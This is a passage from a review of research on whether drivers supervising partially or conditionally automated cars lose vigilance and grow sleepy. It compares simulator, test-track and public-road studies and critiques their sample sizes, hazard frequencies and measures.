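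Hits fell in all three experiments, while false alarms stayed level in the first, fell in the second and rose in the third. The fall in detection is well established for this task, but its cause is not. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, provides some support from real roads. It used a detection task in four production cars, although drivers in such tasks respond to artificial signals instead of hazards.

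### What the harder task showed

In 2019, Greenlee's team varied the difficulty of the monitoring task to test whether underload or overload explained the decline in detection over time. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars appeared every two seconds than when they appeared every four, and fewer when the side was random than when it alternated. Underloaded drivers should have done better on the harder task, so the researchers concluded that resource depletion probably caused the decline.

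The result counts against the simplest underload theory, but it supports depletion less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Drivers can miss hazards in a difficult task from the first minute. If a car is visible for a third of a second on a random side of the road, even a fresh driver may not have time to move her eyes if she is looking the other way. Depletion theorists predict, more specifically, that performance should *decline faster* when the task is harder.

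The averages differed in the predicted direction, with hits falling most in the group with fast, unpredictable cars and least in the group with slow, predictable ones. But the differences in the rate of decline were not statistically significant. With only 15 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Even a clear difference would have been compatible with resource-control theory.

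The questionnaires are just as hard to interpret. Drivers rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the midpoint of the scale, and their distress rose in every group, as overload theorists would expect. Yet drivers who judged 30 cars a minute did not report a higher workload than those who judged 15. The researchers suggest that the questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough, or that drivers don't notice when monitoring becomes harder. The second explanation would raise a safety concern, because drivers who don't notice the extra demand would have no reason to take a break.

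Both versions of the task were also much busier than driving on an empty motorway. Even the easier one required a judgement every four seconds for 40 minutes, while a driver on an empty motorway may go for minutes without having to decide anything. The experiment can therefore show that people have trouble keeping up, but not what happens when they have almost nothing to do. DeLucia herself offered a different explanation when Rice University announced the results, saying that people may get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. The article treats complacency as a separate problem from overload, and the experiment was not designed to measure it.

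### Drives in which performance held up

In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (Körber, Cingel and colleagues, 2015), 20 people supervised a partially automated car for 42.5 minutes on a simulated six-lane motorway. During the drive, they did a reaction-time task that McWilliams and Ward classify as an "oddball" task, in which people receive two kinds of signal, such as a high tone and a low tone, and respond to only one. The researchers also recorded the drivers' eyes and asked about mind-wandering after the first five minutes and again near the end.

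The drivers' reaction times did not change reliably, but their blink frequency, blink duration and pupil size changed, and they reported more mind-wandering at the end of the drive. McWilliams and Ward say this drive induced a vigilance decrement, which is true only if changes in eye measures and mind-wandering count as a decrement.

Reaction times may have stayed steady because the task itself kept the drivers alert. Responding to a regular tone that called for a decision gave them something to do, and McWilliams and Ward suggest that tasks of this kind may prevent the underload they are meant to reveal. Alternatively, the drivers may have had plenty of attention left for an easy task even after some of it had drifted elsewhere. In either case, steady reaction times don't show that the drivers would still have noticed a stopped lorry.

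Experiments with more natural signals have had similar results. McWilliams and Ward describe one in which 22 drivers looked out for red cars during a 40-minute automated drive. In another, drivers looked for a particular billboard during a ten-minute automated drive. Drivers' responses did not slow significantly in either experiment, although both research teams found signs of declining vigilance in other measures.

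Scanlon and colleagues came closest to repeating Greenlee's experiments. Twenty-eight people each spent an hour supervising a simulated car at night and an hour steering it, in varying order. White cars stood at the roadside, and drivers pressed a button when one stuck out into the lane. While they steered, the simulator still controlled the speed, and gusts of wind every 12 to 15 seconds forced them to keep correcting.

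The drivers answered correctly about 99 percent of the time in both conditions, which left little room to detect a decline in accuracy. They responded slightly faster when supervising than when driving manually for the first 20 minutes, then slowed to about the same speed, while their responses in manual driving stayed steady throughout. This difference in pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the two conditions did not differ reliably in any single ten-minute period. The results for eyelid closure were clearer. Drivers' eyes were closed for more of the time under automation, and closure increased over time in both conditions.

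These results probably differ from Greenlee's mainly because the hazards stayed in view longer. Scanlon's cars were visible for 3.5 seconds, until the driver passed them, about ten times as long as in the 2019 experiment. A driver whose attention strayed for a second could still look back and see the hazard. Scanlon's accuracy figures are consistent with Broadbent's conclusion about signals that persist. Dangerous cars were also more common in Scanlon's experiment, at 12 to 15 percent of those on the roadside, so drivers had more reason to expect the next one.

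*Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle* (Brooks, 2024), a smaller study from Old Dominion University in Virginia, provides little evidence either way. Brooks assigned nine people to manual or automated driving and had them press a button when they heard high-pitched tones during four five-minute drives. Neither group's performance declined, and the manual drivers were less accurate overall. Brooks wanted to separate caution, sensitivity and lapses in a driving task, as Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani had done in the laboratory in 2021. That was a good aim, but nine people are too few for it, and 20 minutes broken into short drives gives a decrement little chance to develop.

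Where drivers direct their attention may matter as much as how much of it they have left. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive past billboards for ten minutes with automation and ten without, then gave them a surprise memory test. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them afterwards. They looked less at the billboards towards the end of the automated drive but remembered those just as well. Supervising drivers seem to take in more of the roadside, at least at first. This could help them notice the hazards in Greenlee's and Scanlon's tasks, which stand at the edge of the road, but may not help when traffic stops in their own lane.

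### Sixty-four hazards in forty miles

Drivers in Greenlee's faster groups met 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, and those in the slower groups met 32. In the road trials McWilliams and Ward cite, the driver had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

| | Hazards or interventions per hour | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Greenlee's 2019 experiment, faster groups | 96 | 0.6 miles |
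| Greenlee's 2019 experiment, slower groups | 48 | 1.25 miles |
| Scanlon and colleagues | about 86 to 108 | about half a mile |
| Automated cars in road trials, at 60 mph | 0.24 to 0.4 | 150 to 250 miles |

Hazards in the 2019 experiment were therefore 120 to 400 times as frequent as interventions on the road. At the road rate, a driver would have to cover at least 4,800 miles to meet the 32 hazards that the slower groups met in 40 miles, and most 40-minute drives would include no hazards.

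The road figure is only a rough guide because it comes from trials of more highly automated cars with safety drivers, whose job was to watch. An ordinary Level 2 car may need help more often. Drivers may also intervene early or out of caution, so the number of interventions is not an exact count of hazards. But even if Level 2 drivers had to intervene ten times as often as those safety drivers, the simulated hazards would still be at least 12 times as frequent as interventions on the road.

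Grier and colleagues note that signals usually make up 2 to 5 percent of the events in a vigilance experiment and may be rarer in real jobs. The 2019 experiment was close to that range, at just over 5 percent. Much of the driving research can't be compared in this way because the signal rates weren't reported. Cabrall and colleagues reviewed 69 vigilance tasks and found that, among the tasks that were part of normal driving, researchers had reported how often signals occurred in only 21 percent.

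Drivers should miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rarer. In visual search, people are more likely to overlook a target that seldom appears, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024) reports that earlier driving studies had found it for road hazards too. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), the effect tends to grow as targets become rarer. In one of that study's experiments, every road scene contained a hazard, and people who heard a warning as the hazard appeared responded in 0.28 seconds on average. In another, only half the scenes contained a hazard, and people in the most similar condition took 1.67 seconds. Some of that difference arises because people in the first experiment could respond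 to the warning without checking the road. Motorway drivers meet hazards far less often than people did in even the second experiment.

It is much less clear that rarity makes performance decline *faster*. Greenlee's drivers began with a practice session full of hazards and had to learn that the main drive contained fewer. Someone who has commuted with a Level 2 system for six months already knows that she almost never has to intervene, so she may be slow to suspect a problem from the first mile. That would leave less room for her performance to decline during the drive.

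Harmless events are also rarer on a real road, and the theories predict different effects from this. Depletion theorists should expect attention to decline more slowly than in the simulator, because a driver who doesn't have to judge a parked car every few seconds does less of the work that is supposed to drain her attention. Mind-wandering theorists should expect a faster decline, because fewer events bring her thoughts back to the road. None of the existing experiments used hazards as rare as those on real roads, so we can't tell from them which prediction is right.

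Other features of the simulator probably exaggerate the number of outright misses. Hazards vanished after a third of a second, unlike real lorries, and participants earned course credit, which is a weaker reason to look than avoiding a collision. But realism alone does not prevent a decline. In 2014, James Szalma, Peter Hancock and colleagues moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene and found that detection held steady, which they took as evidence that artificial displays cause the decrement. Greenlee's drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene, and their detection fell. The figure of 7 to 21 percent is best read as the effect of 40 minutes of one demanding task, and it can't be converted into a rate of missed hazards on a motorway.

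### One hazard per driver

Some researchers avoid the problem of frequent hazards by staging only one. Of the 20 articles that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, nine list a single critical event, such as a parked van that pulls out in front of the car. The driver does not expect it and has to brake or steer, which is much closer to responding to a real automation failure than pressing a button for badly parked cars.

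A single event cannot show that a particular driver has got worse during the drive. If she takes two seconds to brake in the thirtieth minute, she may have slowed down, or she may always take two seconds. An earlier test in the fifth minute would have given a comparison, but it would also have led her to expect another hazard.

Funkhouser and Drews (2016), in a pilot study that McWilliams and Ward describe, worked around this with automated drives of two, five and ten minutes. Each of the 24 participants completed drives of different lengths, and they responded more slowly on longer drives. But the longest drive was still short, and participants who had met one emergency were likely to expect the next.

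The usual alternative is to compare groups. Dyani Saxby and colleagues, for example, gave some people a ten-minute drive and others a 30-minute drive before the van pulled out. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, the length of the drive can explain a difference between the averages. But the averages don't show whether everyone reacted a little more slowly or a few people stopped paying attention altogether, and the second is far more dangerous.

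Group comparisons also need many drivers. If 90 percent of people notice a hazard after ten minutes and 80 percent notice it after 40, a researcher who tests each person on one hazard would need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Studies that measure response times can be smaller, because response times carry more information than a count of hits and misses. But the largest sample in McWilliams and Ward's review was 184 drivers, divided among several conditions, and most of the studies had fewer than 40. If a study that small tests each driver on one hazard and finds no difference between short and long drives, that is weak evidence that drivers stay as watchful as they were at the start.

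## How soon do supervising drivers grow tired and sleepy in simulators?

In simulators, supervising drivers show signs of drowsiness within 10 to 20 minutes, and most are sleepy after about 50 minutes. Tiredness is easier to track during a drive than missed hazards, because researchers can film the driver's eyes or ask how she feels without having to stage a hazard. But it is hard to tell how much of the tiredness comes from the automation, since people who steer in simulators get sleepy too.

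### Wind, automation and a parked van

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tried to produce active and passive fatigue on the same simulated road. In their first experiment, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. A third steered against frequent gusts of wind, a third supervised a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest drove normally. The supervising drivers had to watch two red diamonds at the top of the screen and respond if one turned into an arrow, which would mean that the automation had failed, but this never happened. The constant watching makes the task close to Level 2 supervision, although watching for an arrow is easier than watching for failures that the car doesn't signal.

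The students filled in the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire before and after the drive. Engagement fell in all three groups, but by far the most among the supervising drivers. The change accounted for 74 percent of the relevant variation in their scores, against 32 percent for normal drivers and 14 percent for drivers in the wind, who mainly became distressed. Supervising drivers also found the drive the least challenging, even though the researchers had lined the road with schools, farms and pedestrians to keep it interesting. But they reported concentrating on the task about as much as normal drivers did.

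Engagement was reliably lower after 50 minutes than after 10, with the 30-minute groups in between. The experiment is good evidence that engagement falls further under automation than in the other conditions. Engagement also seemed to fall earlier under automation, but the evidence for this is weak, because each group had only 12 people and the difference in timing was not statistically significant.

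In the second experiment, 168 students drove for 10 or 30 minutes under the same three conditions. Then the wind and the automation stopped, and everyone drove by hand on a straight road for four minutes. About two and a half minutes into this manual drive, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

Students who had been supervising took 1.38 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had steered against the wind. At 100 km/h, a supervising student would travel about four and a half metres further before braking than one who had driven normally. The supervising students took 1.02 seconds to steer, compared with 0.65 for those who had driven in the wind. Most of the students hit the van, including all 28 who had supervised for 30 minutes.

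That last figure can't tell us much about how quickly the danger grows. So few people in any group avoided the van that the researchers had to combine the 10-minute and 30-minute groups and test only the difference between the three kinds of drive, which was significant. The differences in response time are also averages over both durations, so they can't show when the slowing began.

Some of the slowing might come from having just taken back the wheel. Students who had been supervising weaved more in the first half-minute of manual driving, but after that they held their lane more steadily than the drivers from the windy road. The windy-road drivers may have steered so quickly because they had practiced correcting the car for up to half an hour, but practice can't explain why normal drivers braked sooner than supervisors. Every driver was already in control when the van appeared, so Saxby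 and colleagues measured an aftereffect of supervising. A driver who still expects the car to brake for her could do worse.

### Sleepiness that steering hides

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues looked for signs of sleep rather than loss of engagement in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021). Fifty-nine people took part in three experiments at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. During one daytime visit, each person steered for one drive of about 48 minutes and supervised for another, in random order. Both drives followed the same quiet country road. The supervised car slowed by itself for three pedestrians and three braking vehicles, and never needed help.

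Participants kept both hands on the wheel throughout and pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign, about every 46 seconds on average. They were not allowed to talk, eat, drink or chew gum. In the third experiment, they listened to a playlist they had chosen on both drives.

Electrodes near the eyes detected slow rolling eye movements, which occur as people fall asleep. After each drive, participants rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and completed a five-minute psychomotor vigilance task. The table gives the averages for supervising first, then manual driving.

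| | Experiment 1 (19 people) | Experiment 2 (20 people) | Experiment 3, with music (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements per drive | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Sleepiness rating after the drive (1–9) | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| Reaction time after the drive (milliseconds) | 318 / 302 | 294 / 273 | 265 / 263 |
| Lapses of more than half a second | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |

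In the first experiment, people drifted toward sleep about once every three minutes while supervising and once every ten while steering. Without music, the first slow eye movement also came earlier under automation. However, people varied widely while supervising, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

The sleepiness ratings are consistent with the eye movements. Supervising moved the average participant's rating by more than half the distance between 5 (neither alert nor sleepy) and 7 (sleepy but able to stay awake without effort). Each difference was only just statistically significant, but three separate groups of people gave the same result.

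The slowing of reaction times was significant only in the second experiment, perhaps because only nine people's scores were available from the first. Flynn-Evans and colleagues compare a slowing of 15 milliseconds with the effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. The slowing is less alarming than this comparison suggests, since a car at 120 km/h travels only half a metre in 15 milliseconds. The lapses are more worrying because they more than doubled after supervising without music, and a driver in a lapse may briefly not respond at all.

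### Does supervising cause sleepiness or reveal it?

The participants slept about six hours a night, according to wrist monitors they wore for two weeks beforehand. They made both drives on the same day, so they were about equally short of sleep for each. Flynn-Evans and colleagues therefore argue that supervising "unmasks" existing sleepiness. Steering demands enough thought and movement to suppress the signs, which appear when the car takes over.

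If this is right, people who sleep less should show more signs of sleep when they supervise, and the link should be weaker when they steer. In the second experiment, each hour less of nightly sleep was associated with about 60 percent more slow eye movements during supervision, but there was no reliable link during manual driving. The result of the first experiment was in the same direction but could be due to chance, and there was no link in the music experiment. The lack of a reliable link in manual driving is also weak evidence, because participants in the second experiment averaged less than one slow eye movement per manual drive, so few that a link with sleep habits would have been hard to detect.

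A Level 3 experiment provides a better test because the researchers controlled how much people slept. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2017), in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, divided 60 people between automated and manual driving on a simulated motorway. Half of each group had slept about five hours and came in the evening, and the other half had slept nearly eight and came during the day. Trained raters scored signs of fatigue in the drivers' faces, such as long blinks and yawns, every five minutes. They treated an average of 1.5 as light fatigue and 3.3 as intermediate. After 20 minutes, the averages were:

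| | Slept about five hours | Slept nearly eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving (Level 3) | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Manual driving | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Short sleep added 1.4 points under automation but only 0.4 in manual driving, as unmasking predicts. The late hour may account for some of this, since only the short sleepers came in the evening. Rested drivers also became less alert under automation. Their average reached 3.3 after 35 minutes, while rested manual drivers never went above 1.5. Several people in both automated groups closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

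So either most people have some hidden sleepiness even after a full night's sleep, or monotony itself adds to drowsiness. If supervising only reveals sleepiness from lost sleep, drivers could be advised that a good night's rest should largely protect them, but the results of Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest that rest mostly delays drowsiness.

### What the music changed

Participants in the third NASA experiment still had far more slow eye movements when supervising and still felt sleepier afterwards, but their reaction times and lapses were about the same after both drives. Flynn-Evans and colleagues conclude that music changed the signs of sleepiness without fully suppressing them, and is not a suitable countermeasure.

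The benefit the researchers attribute to music is also uncertain. Nobody drove both with and without it, so any comparison is between different groups of people. A few people in the earlier experiments slept less than five hours a night, but none of the music listeners did, and that alone could have reduced their lapses. The researchers also paused the playlist during the reaction test, so if music did help, its effect must have continued after it stopped.

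### An hour in ten-minute steps

Scanlon and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute in Oldenburg, Germany, recorded drivers' brain activity and eyelid closure throughout hour-long night drives and compared each ten-minute period with the others. These recordings could show when sleepiness began, unlike ratings and tests taken after a drive.

In the first ten minutes, eyelid closure was already about two and a half times as high when people supervised the automation as when they steered, and in the last ten it was more than three times as high. Alpha, beta and theta waves, which tend to grow stronger with fatigue, were also stronger overall when people supervised.

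Alpha waves rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Recordings from a standard electrode cap showed a reliable increase by the second ten-minute block, and eyelid closure had risen reliably by the third. But alpha rose at about the same rate whether or not people were steering. Like the engagement scores from Saxby's students, this suggests that automation makes drivers more tired overall without clearly making them tire faster.

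A gap in the first ten minutes is early for fatigue and may have other causes. Drivers who aren't steering may look down at the dashboard more, which lowers the eyelids. Closing the eyes strengthens alpha waves even in someone who is wide awake, and moving the hands weakens beta waves. These explanations apply much less to the increases over the hour, because the driver's task stayed the same within each drive.

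Brain-wave results have also differed between laboratories, which is a reason to trust the eye movements more. Flynn-Evans and colleagues found no consistent difference in the strength of brain waves between supervising and steering, although the waves at different points on the scalp were less synchronised when people supervised.

The Oldenburg drivers reported similar sleepiness after the two drives. On the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep), they averaged 2.6 before driving, 4.7 after supervising and 4.3 after steering, and the last two figures were not significantly different. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the drivers were not fully aware of the extra drowsiness that their eyelids showed. An hour in the dark may also have made both drives so dull that the drivers could hardly rank them.

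### How fast it can happen at Level 3

Level 3 experiments add detail on timing because some researchers asked drivers about their sleepiness during the drive. Goncalves, Happee and Bengler (2016), in *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, a study from Munich and Delft, labelled their system Level 3 but told drivers to watch the road at all times, so the task was closer to Level 2. Fifteen people pressed a number on a keypad whenever they felt that their drowsiness had changed. They reached level 5 on the Stanford scale after 13 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 9. (The article prints these figures as seconds, evidently by mistake.)

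The researchers made drowsiness as likely as they could. They tested this group between two and four in the afternoon, after lunch and without coffee, on a straight motorway with no other cars, trees or billboards. Participants sat with their hands in their laps and knew the experiment was about drowsiness. The result shows how fast sleepiness can come on, but 13 minutes can't be taken as typical.

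The camera data did not confirm the drivers' reports. In the last three minutes before the takeover request, their blinks and PERCLOS were no different from those of 16 alert drivers after a three-minute drive, though a comparison of such small groups could easily have missed a modest difference. No driver crashed, and drowsy drivers responded to the request about as quickly as alert ones but swerved harder.

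In a more recent Level 3 experiment, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026, *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*) had people sit through 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do. Eighty percent showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Participants' heart rates fell and they blinked more often. Beta waves made up a smaller share of their brain activity, whereas Scanlon's group found stronger beta waves during supervision. Both findings can be true, because the share can shrink if other waves grow faster, but a designer of an alarm based on beta waves would have to choose carefully between measuring their strength and their share.

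Few drivers tire as steadily as the averages suggest. In Coyne (2025), *Merging psychology and technology*, a doctoral thesis from the same research programme, fatigue during prolonged automation peaked repeatedly, with brief recoveries in between. *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), from Munich, also reports phases of fatigue, which began at different times in different people, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. A driver could therefore be close to sleep in the twentieth minute and alert again in the twenty-fifth, when a check would miss the earlier drowsiness.

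### A timeline of the first signs

The table arranges these results by time and adds the fall in hazard detection that Greenlee's group found.

| Time into the drive | Sign | Source | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | Eyelids closed more than in manual driving | Scanlon and colleagues | 2 |
| 10–20 minutes | Fewer hazards detected than at the start | Greenlee and colleagues | 2 |
| 10–20 minutes | Stronger alpha waves than at the start, in supervising and steering combined | Scanlon and colleagues | 2 and manual |
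| About 13 minutes | High drowsiness by the driver's own report, after lunch without coffee | Goncalves and colleagues | 3, but told to watch the road |
| 15–25 minutes | Intermediate fatigue visible to raters, after short sleep | Vogelpohl and colleagues | 3 |
| 20–30 minutes | Eyelids closed more than at the start | Scanlon and colleagues | 2 |
| 20–40 minutes | Most phases of fatigue | *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* | 3 |
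| By 30 minutes | Lower engagement; slower braking just after supervising | Saxby and colleagues | 2 |
| About 35 minutes | Intermediate fatigue visible to raters, after normal sleep | Vogelpohl and colleagues | 3 |
| By 48 minutes | Sleepier than after manual driving; more lapses without music | Flynn-Evans and colleagues | 2 |
| By 50 minutes | Signs of sleepiness in 80 percent of drivers | Coyne and colleagues | 3 |

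The rows marked "by" give the time when researchers measured a change, which may have begun much earlier. The other rows come from drivers who differed in age and sleep and drove at different times of day, so the order of the signs is only approximate. For example, drivers in Munich felt drowsy before their eyes showed it, while the eyes of drivers in Oldenburg showed a difference that their ratings did not. One reason may be that the Munich drivers rated themselves during the drive and the Oldenburg drivers afterwards. McWilliams and Ward caution that ratings after a drive depend on how well people remember their state during it.

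Drowsiness is unlikely to explain all of the early vigilance decrement. Greenlee's drivers were already missing more hazards in the second ten minutes, when few rested drivers in the other experiments were visibly sleepy. Drowsiness could still add to the errors later in a drive.

### Dull roads, no danger and no way out

Several features of these experiments probably make drivers sleepy sooner than an ordinary journey would. The roads were often extremely dull. Drivers in Oldenburg could see only 80 to 100 metres of dark road, with no scenery. The NASA laboratory was dim and quiet. Dullness can't be the whole explanation, because engagement also fell on Saxby's more varied road.

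The lack of danger may matter more. Nobody who nods off in a simulator gets hurt, whether they are supervising or steering. Saxby's normal drivers also lost engagement, and the NASA participants had some slow eye movements even while steering. The difference between supervising and manual driving is therefore a better guide to the effect of automation than the number of minutes before people get sleepy. Even that difference could change on a real road, where fear of a crash might keep supervisors awake or might do more to keep manual drivers awake.

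Participants also had to endure the monotony, whereas a private driver who feels sleepy can talk, open a window, switch the automation off or stop for coffee. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) gave drivers some of this freedom by letting them decide when to switch the automation on, but this did not relieve their fatigue. According to McWilliams and Ward, engagement fell more among people who used the automation than among those who drove without it. However, people who were already tired may have been more willing to hand over control, and choosing when to use automation offers much less relief than choosing to stop.

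Other features of the simulator studies suggest that they understate how tired and sleepy drivers become. Most of the sessions took place during the day, and many of the participants were students in their twenties. The NASA participants had to hold the wheel, and Flynn-Evans and colleagues suspect that drivers would become sleepy sooner if they drove hands-free. None of the drives lasted much more than an hour, whereas a driver on a long motorway journey may supervise for three or four hours, partly after dark.

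## Do drivers grow sleepier in real cars, on test tracks and public roads?

Drivers who supervise automation in real cars grow sleepier than drivers who steer, but mostly at night after too little sleep. Rested drivers on a daytime motorway show little or no difference. The effect appeared larger in simulators.

Studies in real cars have their own problems. On a test track, the researcher decides when the automation is on, but the driver circles a closed course. Drivers on their own commutes choose when to use the system, and they may switch it on in the same conditions that make people sleepy anyway. VTI, the Swedish road research institute, spent about 20 years moving its experiments on sleepy drivers from simulators to test tracks and then to public roads. In an interview for *The eego sports project showcase*, a page from the EEG equipment maker ANT Neuro, its researchers say they have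 learnt that they need the realism of public roads.

### Circling a test track

In *(Over)Trust in Automated Driving*, Kundinger, Wintersberger and Riener (2019) had 30 people in two age groups ride for 45 minutes in a Level 2 car on a test track. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale during the ride and their trust in the car before and after it. Even this short ride raised their trust, and those who trusted the car more were drowsier.

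This is a difference between people on the same kind of ride, so it can't show how much of the drowsiness came from the automation and how much from 45 minutes on a closed course. It also doesn't show that trust makes people drowsy. A driver who trusts the car may stop checking it and get drowsy, but an easy-going person might both trust the car and relax enough to doze. Age alone could also produce the link, if the younger drivers on the track were the more trusting ones. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies, found younger drivers more prone to drowsiness than older ones, and Kundinger, Riener and colleagues, in *Drowsiness Detection and Warning in Manual and Automated Driving*, found that automation raised sleepiness ratings in a simulator, especially among younger people.

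Kundinger, Riener and Sofra (2020) compared automated and manual driving on a test track in *Driver drowsiness in automated and manual driving*. Other researchers cite that comparison as evidence that automation tires drivers more. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) do so in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, although their own track experiment found no such difference at Level 2.

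Figalová's group tested 23 adults who had no experience of automated cars, using a prototype Volkswagen Golf on a track in Stuttgart. The car went round a two-kilometre loop at 50 km/h, slowing to 20 km/h in the curves. Each person made three 17-minute rides, in varying order. On the manual ride, they drove at those speeds themselves. On the Level 2 ride, the researchers told them to supervise the system constantly and step in if it failed. On the Level 3 ride, the researchers told them that the car would alert them in advance if they needed to take over.

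People were 0.83 points sleepier on the Karolinska scale after the Level 3 ride than after the manual one, and their alpha waves were stronger. They also rated the workload lower for the Level 3 ride than for the other two. The Level 2 ride did not differ reliably from manual driving on any of these measures. Figalová and colleagues summarise their results as more sleepiness at Level 3 than in both other rides, but the difference from Level 2 was not statistically significant.

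The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to. Seventeen minutes is short, because many signs of fatigue in the simulators appeared only after 20 or 30 minutes. The sample was also small, and the difference in sleepiness between Level 3 and manual driving only just reached statistical significance (p = .039), so the experiment would probably have missed a Level 2 effect half as large.

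### What the duty to watch may add

In the Stuttgart experiment, the car steered and kept its speed on both automated rides, which differed mainly in what the researchers had told the driver to do. Telling drivers to supervise raised their workload score by about 11 points, bringing it close to that of manual driving. Supervising therefore seems to take effort, which may delay sleepiness. This would fit the review of 29 studies, which found that drowsiness tended to rise with both the level of automation and the length of the drive.

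A related track experiment suggests that this effort doesn't make drivers more responsive to everything around them. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) played sounds to 30 people during the same three kinds of ride. Most were ordinary beeps, but a few were new and unexpected. About 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, the brain produces an electrical response called the P3a, which is larger when a person pays more attention to the sound. The P3a was smaller at both Level 2 and Level 3 than in manual driving, although people rated Level 2 as demanding as manual driving.

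The researchers could not tell whether supervising drivers had withdrawn attention from their surroundings or were using it for something else. Earlier simulator studies had found the opposite, a weaker response during manual driving, so the result needs repeating. The Level 2 ride also included a staged failure, in which the car drifted out of its lane after about seven minutes. Seeing this gave drivers a good reason to keep watching for the next ten minutes, whereas drivers on a motorway may go for hours without such a reason.

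Having to supervise may also protect the driver less as she learns to trust the car. Figalová's group told its Level 3 drivers that the car would warn them if it needed help, and a Level 2 driver may come to believe the same after enough trouble-free miles. In Kundinger's study, the more trusting riders were drowsier. Nobody has directly tested whether trust has this effect. But the participants in NASA's simulator also had to supervise, and they still grew sleepier than when they steered, so that duty can't keep everyone alert for long.

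### A Swedish motorway by day and by night

The largest road experiment, reported in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021), studied 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway. The researchers compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, both in the daytime after a full night's sleep and at night after sleep deprivation. They expected automation to cause more fatigue by giving drivers too little to do.

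Driving at night increased sleepiness much more than automation did. Drivers felt markedly sleepier at night, and measures of their blinks, eyelids, pupils and heart rates also showed greater sleepiness. Automation made them feel slightly sleepier and was accompanied by longer blinks, smaller pupils, a slower heart rate and stronger alpha and theta brain waves. Most of this increase in sleepiness occurred on night drives, and automation had little or no effect on fatigue during the day.

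Some of these bodily signs could have a cause other than sleepiness. A person who isn't steering has less to do, and that alone might slow the heart. *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (2022), which used manual and partially automated driving on real roads, raises this problem for heart-rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats. Pupils also shrink when mental effort falls. The daytime drives are a partial check, because the car steered then too, yet drivers showed little sign of added fatigue. Drivers' own ratings don't rely on bodily signs, but people who know that the car is steering may rate themselves as sleepier because they expect to be.

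The Swedish results fit the "unmasking" explanation that Flynn-Evans and colleagues proposed for their simulator results, since a rested driver in the morning has little hidden sleepiness to unmask. They fit less well with the Level 3 simulator study by Vogelpohl's group, in which rested drivers also grew tired. Those drivers did not have to watch the road and had no real traffic around them, and either difference could explain why they tired.

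The Swedish experiment always combined lost sleep with night-time driving, so it can't show which matters more. It also leaves out a very common kind of driver, the commuter who went to bed late. Such a driver may be more like the NASA participants, who were mildly short of sleep and grew sleepier even by day, than like Ahlström's rested drivers.

More sleepiness doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes, because a Level 2 car will usually keep a drowsy driver in a lane she might drift out of if she were steering. Ahlström and colleagues leave open whether this help makes up for the added sleepiness.

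### Thirty commuters in Utah

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, studied drivers on journeys they would have made anyway, rather than on drives whose time and distance a researcher had set. They lent Level 2 cars to 30 people around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks of commuting. The drivers were 18 to 55 years old, had never used such a system, and travelled at least 20 minutes each way on an interstate (motorway). They drove alone, with a camera recording their faces and hands.

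After training, the researchers encouraged the drivers to use the automation on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable doing so. But on one randomly chosen day each week, they told them not to use it at all. For comparison, they picked another day from the same week with similar weather, on which the driver had been free to choose. This gave them three kinds of driving:

| Kind of driving | When it happened | Hours of video coded |
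|---|---|---|
| Automation | On free days, when the driver had switched it on | 124 |
| Manual by choice | On the same free days, when the driver had left it off | 37 |
| Manual by instruction | On the days without automation | 136 |

Coders then watched all 297 hours of video and marked every yawn, heavy eyelid and nodding head. The researchers used painter's tape to cover the part of the monitor that showed whether the car was steering, so the coders wouldn't know. More than half of the videos were coded by at least two people, and the coders agreed closely.

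Drivers showed more visible fatigue with automation than when they chose to drive by hand (p = .016), but not reliably more than on days when they had to drive by hand (p = .353). Fatigue did not change reliably over the weeks in any of the three conditions.

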